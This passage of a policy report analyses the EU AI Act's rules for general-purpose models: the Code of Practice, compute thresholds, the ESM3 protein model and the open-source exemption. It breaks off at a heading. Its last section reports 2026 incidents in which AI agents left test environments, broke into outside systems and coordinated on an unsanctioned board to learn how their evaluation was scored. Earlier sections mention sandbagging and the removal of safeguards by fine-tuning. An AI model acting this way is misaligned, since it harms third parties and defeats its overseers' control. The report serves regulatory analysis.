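# How AI safety researchers, scholars and industry judge the EU AI Act

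## What the Act asks of the most capable AI models, and why many safety researchers back it

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a binding law on how companies and public bodies may build, sell and use artificial intelligence in the European Union. Chatham House, in *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), called it by far the most comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. Most of the Act's articles concern particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. A much smaller set covers the companies that make the most capable AI models, and people who study catastrophic risk from AI care mostly about these. Some of the Act's sharper critics would scrap the rules on uses and keep the rules on models.

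### How the law is built

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021 and modelled it on EU product-safety law, which requires manufacturers to meet set requirements before they can sell products such as toys or lifts. The Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, with requirements that depend on how the AI is used. The Act prohibits nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. The next level, high-risk systems, covers AI used in a listed sensitive field, such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of a product, such as a surgical robot. Makers of these systems have a long list of duties. Limited-risk systems carry light transparency duties, and the rest carry almost none.

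That scheme had no obvious place for a model not built for a particular use. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, midway through the legislative process, negotiators turned their attention to what people then called foundation models or frontier models (Carey 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*). Lawmakers settled on the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Any company or person that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider" and must produce some documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models have further obligations because the Act treats those models as a possible source of "systemic risk".

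Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and much of the later argument depends on its wording. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products that others build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 operations.

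The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages, according to the Council of the EU. The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand risk mitigation, restrict or recall a model and impose fines, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027, according to a Commission statement reported by Verdict.

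### The four duties of Article 55

The systemic-risk rules are in Article 55, which is short. The wording is available in *Article 55*, a page on the website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

A provider must evaluate its model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and documenting the results. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the European Commission, emphasises testing before the model first goes on the market and allows either in-house or independent outside testers.

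The provider's broadest and least definite duty is to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, release or use.

The provider has to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

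Finally, the provider must maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The main worry is theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model and can strip out the safeguards its maker trained into it.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is too high. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act relatively vague on how providers should carry out their duties. The Code of Practice is meant to provide the missing detail.

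### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for those under Article 55. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way for providers to show compliance. CSET goes further and describes a "presumption of conformity" for signatories. However, the opening page of the safety chapter states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

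The Commission appointed nine outside experts to lead the drafting of that chapter. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on model evaluations; Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist and Turing Award winner; and Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament. Siméon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, described the six vice-chairs in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Security Institute, and Alexander Zacherl joined it early. Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung came from AI governance research groups, Daniel Privitera had worked on AI risk management in Germany, and Anka Reuel was a doctoral student at Stanford. None of these posts is at a company that builds frontier models, but such companies and civil society groups commented on the drafts.

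The finished text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every signatory with a model in scope must examine:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- Loss of control: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
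- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for instance by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, but the Code gives no fixed list of these risks.

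Before a release, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The core of the Framework is a set of risk tiers for each of the four named risks, defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model has reached. The company also estimates when one of its models will reach a higher tier. To assess the model it plans to release, the company develops scenarios of how each risk could come about, runs evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It then compares the result with its tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must either add safeguards and repeat the assessment or hold the model back.

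The company reports the results in a Model Report, which it has to send to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. Companies that the office considers to be acting in good faith can have up to 15 more business days. In the report, the company has to justify why the risks are acceptable and state under what conditions that justification would fail. It also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can look at the model's behaviour directly instead of depending on the company's summary. If the company used no independent outside evaluators, it has to explain why.

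After release the company keeps monitoring the model. With an exception for models no riskier than one already cleared, it gives outside evaluators free access, including to the model's written-out reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. For its most capable models it normally updates the Model Report at least every six months. Samwald and colleagues also turned the Act's "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

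| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The Commission's list shows 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and prove compliance some other way.

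### The case for the rules

While the Code was still being drafted, Bengio said he wanted it to put companies that make models on an equal footing and to encourage new ideas in AI safety, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex. A familiar argument for the first aim is that a company that spends three extra months on testing falls behind a rival that does not, and that a rule binding both removes this disadvantage. By May 2025 Bengio was calling the drafting process "exemplary" and said he was "very proud of what we have achieved", according to Hersey (2025) in *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*.

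When the Code came out, all nine chairs and vice-chairs signed a statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". They had spent nine months writing it and so were likely to judge it favourably, but most of their statement lists things that could still go wrong. The drafters had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and they warned that the compute threshold might soon cover many more. They asked for regular updates, a protected channel for whistleblowers and far more staff at the AI Office.

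Outside assessments carry more weight here. CSET, which had no chair on the drafting team, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". It had evidence from recent reviews of frontier companies, which found that almost none had defined what level of risk they would accept. In one review, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism. This evidence supports the claim that the Code demands more than companies were doing in mid-2025, but it cannot show that following the Code makes models safer.

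CSET especially values the tiers because a company has to fix them before it knows how its next model will score. Otherwise it would be deciding how much risk is tolerable with a finished product waiting and competitors releasing theirs. CSET also expects work done to meet EU requirements to benefit users everywhere, because training a frontier model costs so much that companies are unlikely to build a separate one for the EU. A company could, however, withhold a model from Europe. CSET's main regret is that signatories publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only where managing systemic risk requires it, so outside researchers can check little.

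Others make the case in more general terms. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the Berlin think tank interface, called the Code the world's first major effort to translate high-level AI safety principles into practice. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the two members of the European Parliament who lead its working group on the Act, welcomed the Code as timely and practical. Kristo Lehtonen, who directs international programmes at Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, asks whether people will remain able to understand and steer increasingly sophisticated systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises Lehtonen's argument that Europe's risk-based model is the most sustainable in the long run because it provides the means to manage the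 risks that developers themselves warn about. Lehtonen adds that the EU has to implement the Act effectively and keep it up to date. Neither Lehtonen nor Risto Uuk, who writes the newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, was among the chairs of the safety chapter.

The most telling support may come from Simon Grimm, who dislikes most of the law. Grimm writes about European technology policy in his newsletter and was not one of the drafters. In *Let Europeans use AI*, he argues that the high-risk rules are unworkable, using the example of a maths teacher who builds a quiz tool that sets each pupil homework at the right level. Grimm made a version in 20 minutes, but to use it in a school, the teacher might need a risk management system, data governance measures, an entry in an EU database and an assessment of fundamental rights. He says nobody can predict all the uses of AI in advance,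 just as nobody in 1882 could have listed the uses of electricity.

Yet Grimm finds the systemic-risk rules "worth preserving". They apply only to the most powerful models, so a teacher never has to deal with them, and they address the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. He suspects that safety advocates keep quiet about the high-risk rules because they fear that reopening any part of the Act would also open up the rules on models. He thinks their silence is a mistake, because politicians may cut the law's best and worst parts together if frustration with it grows, and because advocates would gain credibility by helping to repair the bad parts.

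### Who decides what systemic risk means

These obligations rest on the concept of "systemic risk", which Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, thinks is too indefinite to regulate. In finance, where the term comes from, it means cascading failure within a system of banks and markets, with well-documented cases such as the 2008 crisis. The Act stretches it to cover whatever advanced models might do to society. Carey cites a taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues that lists thirteen categories of systemic risk and fifty contributing factors. The test for high-impact capabilities is also circular, since it compares a model with the most advanced models of the time. Carey concludes that lawmakers did not know what the danger was and wrote their uncertainty into the law as if it were a category.

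Carey draws a comparison with EU fishing rules, which relied on a scientific belief that later changed. Regulators used the best science of the day to set mesh sizes for nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later came to suspect that taking the large fish damaged the genetic stock. Carey says the science of AI models is at an even earlier stage. Someone still has to define what the category covers, and he argues that this task falls to the companies that create the risk, through their own risk assessments and their part in drafting the Code. He does not conclude that general-purpose AI should go unregulated. He wrote while the Code was still in draft, so his prediction can fairly be checked against the final text.

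The final text goes against him on which risks count. A signatory cannot decide that loss of control is too speculative to examine, because the Code names it. The experts who wrote the list of risks came from universities and research institutes, and it looks like the agenda of AI safety researchers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticizes the list for this resemblance. During the negotiations, some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and others wanted equal attention for harms such as discrimination. The resulting compromise includes fundamental rights among the general types of risk but not among the four that every signatory must examine. Carey had noticed the lower status of fundamental rights in a draft and attributed it to a preference for risks that engineers can quantify. That explanation is doubtful, since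 loss of control is about as hard to quantify as anything on the list.

Hacker and colleagues also fault the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On the reading they consider most defensible, a risk counts only if frontier models make it significantly worse than older models do. A danger that is equally severe in old and new models therefore does not count, however severe it is. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status because better models have appeared, even if its own risks are unchanged. The Act combines the questions of what a systemic risk is and which companies should carry the duties, and Hacker and colleagues would separate them.

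Carey is largely right about how much risk is too much, because under Measure 4.1 of the Code each company defines its own risk tiers and justifies its own standard of acceptability. Two companies with equally dangerous models could set different limits. CSET responds that a limit set in advance still binds the company, but Measure 1.3 loosens it by letting the company update its Framework, including the tiers, as long as it records how and why and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Having to explain the change to a regulator does constrain the company, but only to the extent that the regulator is willing to object.

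Carey's remaining worry is that the systemic-risk rules cover models, while the harm comes from the products built on them. The drafters partly addressed this by asking signatories to consider, when assessing a model, the software others may integrate it into and the computing power available when it runs. But the company that builds the product takes on no duties under the chapter.

Kristina Khutsishvili, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes a related criticism in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025). She writes that the Act borrows the vocabulary of AI safety but leaves out its more fundamental concepts: alignment (whether a system pursues what people intend), control, and corrigibility (whether it lets people correct it or switch it off). She adds that the final Code does not fix this. Her claim does not match the texts. Recital 110 of the Act, from which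 she quotes a different passage, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Code's definition of loss of control covers misalignment, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals, the last of which is a lack of corrigibility. Its glossary also classes it as deception when a model detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms.

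Khutsishvili is more convincing when she says that the law treats contested concepts, such as loss of control, as settled. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for this kind of behaviour, notes in *All Governances Papers* that the term now appears in the Code, in Californian law and in company policies, while policymakers still lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of what it means. The Code makes this problem worse. For most systemic risks, a company may use another criterion where tiers do not suit, but tiers are mandatory for the four named risks, which include loss of control. The company therefore has to define a measurable tier for a risk that the field has not agreed how to measure.

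In *Global AI Governance Overview*, a survey of more than 40 regulatory documents, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) raise the same difficulty from the perspective of companies that have to comply. They find that the Code prescribes the structure of a risk framework in detail but gives "insufficient operational guidance" on turning it into a working system. They also describe the Code as requiring quantitative risk indicators, but the final text is looser. Under Measure 3.4, an estimate may be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", provided that the method behind it is at least state of the art.

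One defence of this looseness is that a number fixed in July 2025 would have rested on evaluations that later models have outgrown. The drafters tied the standard to the state of the art so that it would rise with the science. They also wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. The approach is reasonable where good tests exist, as they do for some cyber and biological capabilities. For loss of control, the AI Office has to judge whether a company's rating of "moderate" is justified, with no agreed measure for doing so.

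## Which models the law covers: the protein model ESM3, the compute threshold and the open-source exemption

The duties in Article 55 apply only to models that the Act classifies, under Articles 51 and 52, as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model must be general-purpose to qualify, so a dangerous model that does only one kind of thing can fall outside these rules.

### How Article 51 works

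Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if "appropriate technical tools", including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. Because this test is hard to apply, the Act also presumes these capabilities once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends.

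The provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the evidence does not persuade the Commission, the model stays under the rules.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model that passes the capability test. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider: the number of parameters, the data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament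 or the member states can block.

Developers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Model | Parameters at work per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | 10^25 threshold |
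|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Below |
| Same model, trained longer | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Above |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |

The parameter and token counts for the two real models come from the technical reports of DeepSeek and Meta. Using all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold. But the model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the lower estimate is the right one. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the compute. By the end of 2024, the presumption therefore covered Llama 3.1 405B but not the stronger DeepSeek-V3.

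### ESM3 and the meaning of "general-purpose"

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins, made by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies what is known about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The versions with 7 and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's interface, which filters requests for safety.

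Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the systemic-risk rules should cover models like ESM3. They divide the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They call these ratings subjective and did no experiments. They also cite Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale says it removed viruses and listed toxins from the open model's training data. The evidence that ESM3 itself is dangerous is therefore thin, but whether the rules cover it also matters for its successors.

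ESM3 is well below the compute threshold. Qureshi and colleagues give a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a ninth of the threshold, and attribute it to the smallest version. That looks like a mistake, because training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The published figure is much closer to what the 98-billion-parameter version would need. The difference matters for a second, lower threshold in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The largest ESM3 meets the compute condition. The small open version, which an attacker could download and which the paper concentrates on, meets neither condition.

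The Commission could in principle designate ESM3 regardless of both thresholds, because Article 51 sets no minimum compute for designation. Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII names biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider. But the Commission can only designate general-purpose models, and ESM3 may not be one. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". ESM3 generates sequences, predicts structures and annotates functions, which could count as distinct tasks or as one task in several forms.

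Recital 98 gives the strongest support for reading the Act broadly enough to cover ESM3. It suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict missing parts of the data), and ESM3 fits that description. But Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as its examples, and the guidelines say that no other modality gives a model as wide a range of capabilities as language does. The guidelines also exclude models built specifically for weather or physical systems. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 today.

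Their case for designation is weaker than they suggest. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII makes sense even if ESM3 is not covered, since it would fit a language model that also reads and writes DNA. They also say little about the definition of high-impact capabilities, which are those that match the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues note that the Annex XIII criteria remain connected to that comparison. ESM3 may be at the frontier of protein design, but it cannot write English or code. To designate it, the Commission would have to defend two strained readings of the Act, quite possibly in court.

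Qureshi and colleagues prefer to combine designation with new guidelines that drop the language requirement or recognise generality within a single field. The Commission could rewrite the guidelines by itself, but it cannot use them to widen the Act. They also propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take years, but it would address the actual problem. Another of their suggestions is to add biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which would do nothing about misuse inside the Union. No remedy would recall the copies of the open model that people have already downloaded.

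### A fixed number in a moving field

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that frontier developers' training compute has doubled about every six months. As training compute grows, a fixed threshold covers more and more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so capable models can fall below the threshold. Raising it would exclude more of the models that are behind the frontier, but would also let more capable models escape coverage.

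The second effect is large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. According to the research group Epoch AI, such estimates combine the trend in capabilities with data on the compute behind each model, then statistically separate the gains from more compute from the gains from better software. If the sixfold rate held for three years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^25 ÷ 6^3, or about 5 × 10^22, which is below even the 10^23 line for being general-purpose. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold for algorithmic progress, but it contains no formula or timetable.

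Lowering the compute threshold would not fully solve this. As Hacker and colleagues note, a model can lose its systemic-risk status because better ones have appeared, and by the time 5 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model as capable as today's best, the best models will be more capable still.

Another criticism is that the threshold ignores the compute a model uses after training, when it can reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when answering. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they would put two models with the same capability on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

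Compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, counts towards the total because Recital 111 includes all the work done to improve a model before deployment. But it can add far more capability than its share of the total would suggest. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical results in pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

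Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue on principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another. They expect the threshold to become a poor proxy for risk as developers turn to small specialised models and to distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. They want the AI Office to reconsider the threshold. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI models, gave support or input for the project to their think tank, CERRE, though CERRE says that sponsors bear no responsibility for the contents. Hacker and colleagues make a similar criticism from the opposite political direction. They worry that the threshold would miss a small model built deep into critical infrastructure but cover an expensive model that few people use.

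All of this assumes that the compute figures the providers report are right. Ansari's paper on hardware points out that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of verifying them.

### Would 10^26 be better?

The most concrete proposal for change comes from Erben and colleagues, who, according to Ansari, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has criticized a proposed US cutoff of 10^25 for similar reasons. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks puts leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, and fears that the cost of compliance would give rich laboratories an advantage over small ones.

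*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) weakened this case in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to an OpenAI proposal to slow AI development by limiting pretraining results, and he disclosed some of Anthropic's figures. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that set new records, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes a further remark that many used "considerably less" and states that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

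With a threshold of 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover most of the 2026 models from one of the world's leading AI companies. The Commission could still cover them through the capability test or by designating them, but it would have to make the case for each model itself, whereas today the provider has to explain why its model should be excluded. Anthropic has signed the Code and might carry on as before, but a company that wanted to avoid the rules could wait for the Commission to act.

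Kaplan said "most", and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the higher threshold would cover those models and miss the ones just below them. Nesov's reply also shows how little outsiders know about training compute. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but concluded after the disclosure that several of them were probably below 10^26.

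Sacks's point about small companies still holds. A developer well behind the frontier may cross the 10^25 threshold and face duties written with a handful of large laboratories in mind. The right to rebut the presumption seems a better solution than a higher threshold, provided the Commission is willing to accept good arguments.

### Compute as a first filter

Few of the threshold's defenders claim that it measures danger. Ansari gives the standard reasons for using compute anyway: a large training run needs a power-hungry data centre that is hard to hide, governments can restrict access to the chips, and compute can be measured as a number. Regulators also benefit because developers can calculate compute from the planned size of the model and its data before training begins, whereas benchmark scores don't exist until there is a model to test. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reviews critics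 and defenders and concludes that training thresholds are useful for deciding which models need a closer look, but not enough by themselves.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a fuller scheme. It is one of six outside studies published by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it gives Joaquin Vanschoren's opinions, not the Commission's. Vanschoren argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model some way behind the frontier may still be unusually likely to help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren therefore recommends classifying models using both capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. A companion study adds the number of users as a criterion.

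Safety testing is expensive, so Vanschoren would do it in two stages. Every general-purpose model would first take cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a minimum, showed warning signs or were meant for sensitive fields like medicine would then take detailed tests for particular risks, such as biological weapons. A group of experts would set the minimum and update the tests, and Vanschoren suggests a revision every six months.

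This would catch some models that a compute threshold misses, and Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add benchmarks. The first stage is a weak point because it relies on quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, and Vanschoren says that evaluation in both areas is at an early stage. Using tests for classification also gives companies a reason to do badly on them. Vanschoren recognises the danger of gaming and "strategic underperformance" and asks for standard procedures to prevent it. A company can misreport its compute too, but training a model to score badly does not change how much compute it used. For now, benchmarks make more sense for including models below the threshold than for excluding models above it. Neither use would help with ESM3, because the scheme starts with models that are already general-purpose.

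### The open-source exemption

Providers of general-purpose models have four duties under Article 53, and the open-source exemption removes two of them. A provider that releases its model openly doesn't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or supply information to companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data because, as Recital 104 explains, releasing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it.

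To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that limit use to research or non-commercial purposes or cap the number of users. Llama 3.1 would fail even if it were below the compute threshold, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The exemption is meant for releases like DeepSeek's updated V3, which came out under the permissive MIT licence in March 2025.

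The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. According to Recital 104, being transparent and openly licensed is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the rules. Publishing the weights reveals a good deal about how a model works, so less paperwork seems reasonable, but it doesn't make the model less capable of harm. Recital 112 adds that the AI Office should hear about such models early, because measures to ensure compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after an open release.

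Some critics think the exemption is too generous. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) compared more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness. They found that many supposedly open models were "open weight" at best, with little information about their training data, and warned against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence. The guidelines have since dealt with restrictive licences, but a provider can still qualify if it withholds its training data and code and publishes only the required summary.

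A more serious criticism is that the exemption covers risky models as long as they stay below the threshold. Qureshi and colleagues stress that open access makes ESM3 available to groups with few resources. But Article 55 doesn't require closed models below the threshold to be tested for biological risks either, so the exemption isn't why these models go untested. It does deprive the AI Office of technical documentation that might have alerted it to a model worth designating.

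In *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other organisations asked lawmakers for proportionate rules that would treat open development differently. They largely got them for models below the Act's compute threshold, but above it open developers have the same duties as closed ones. They have much less power to carry out those duties, because they can't see who is running copies of their models, or repair or recall those copies. Ansari finds that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, removes the safeguards inside a model, although controls on a hosting platform can survive it.

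The person who does the fine-tuning will usually have no duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer therefore remains responsible for a model it no longer controls.

Before release, an open developer can still test the model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it, and keep the weights private if the results are bad. For such a developer, the systemic-risk rules are therefore mostly about whether to publish the weights at all, and a company built on publishing them has an obvious reason to object.

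## AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026: the law's reach and the regulator's resources

In 2026, several AI models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, for instance by writing and running code. The companies involved, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had all signed the Code of Practice, including its commitments on loss of control. But much of the Act applies only if a company places a model on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happens in a test.

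### The incidents

The earliest known case happened in May, when OpenAI's agents infiltrated RubyGems, which distributes software for the programming language Ruby. RubyGems stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved and said they had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information.

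In July, OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two models took part, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

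Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had apparently treated them as part of the exercise.

### Did OpenAI have to report them?

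OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems break-in. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law, because providers have to report only "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) defines by a list of results such as death or serious harm to property. A break-in is not on the list, so the Commission would have to show that it led to a listed result, for example that the damage to RubyGems amounted to serious harm to property.

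The Code does cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but its five-day deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. Euractiv described the RubyGems incident as recently discovered, so OpenAI may have missed the deadline by months or by days, depending on when it traced the attack to its own agents.

Commentators disagree about which incidents the Act requires companies to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, judges that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI filed. On either reading, a company could keep quiet about an escape and argue afterwards that it broke no rule. A definition of reportable incidents that expressly included unauthorised access by a model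 would remove much of this doubt.

### The Commission's response

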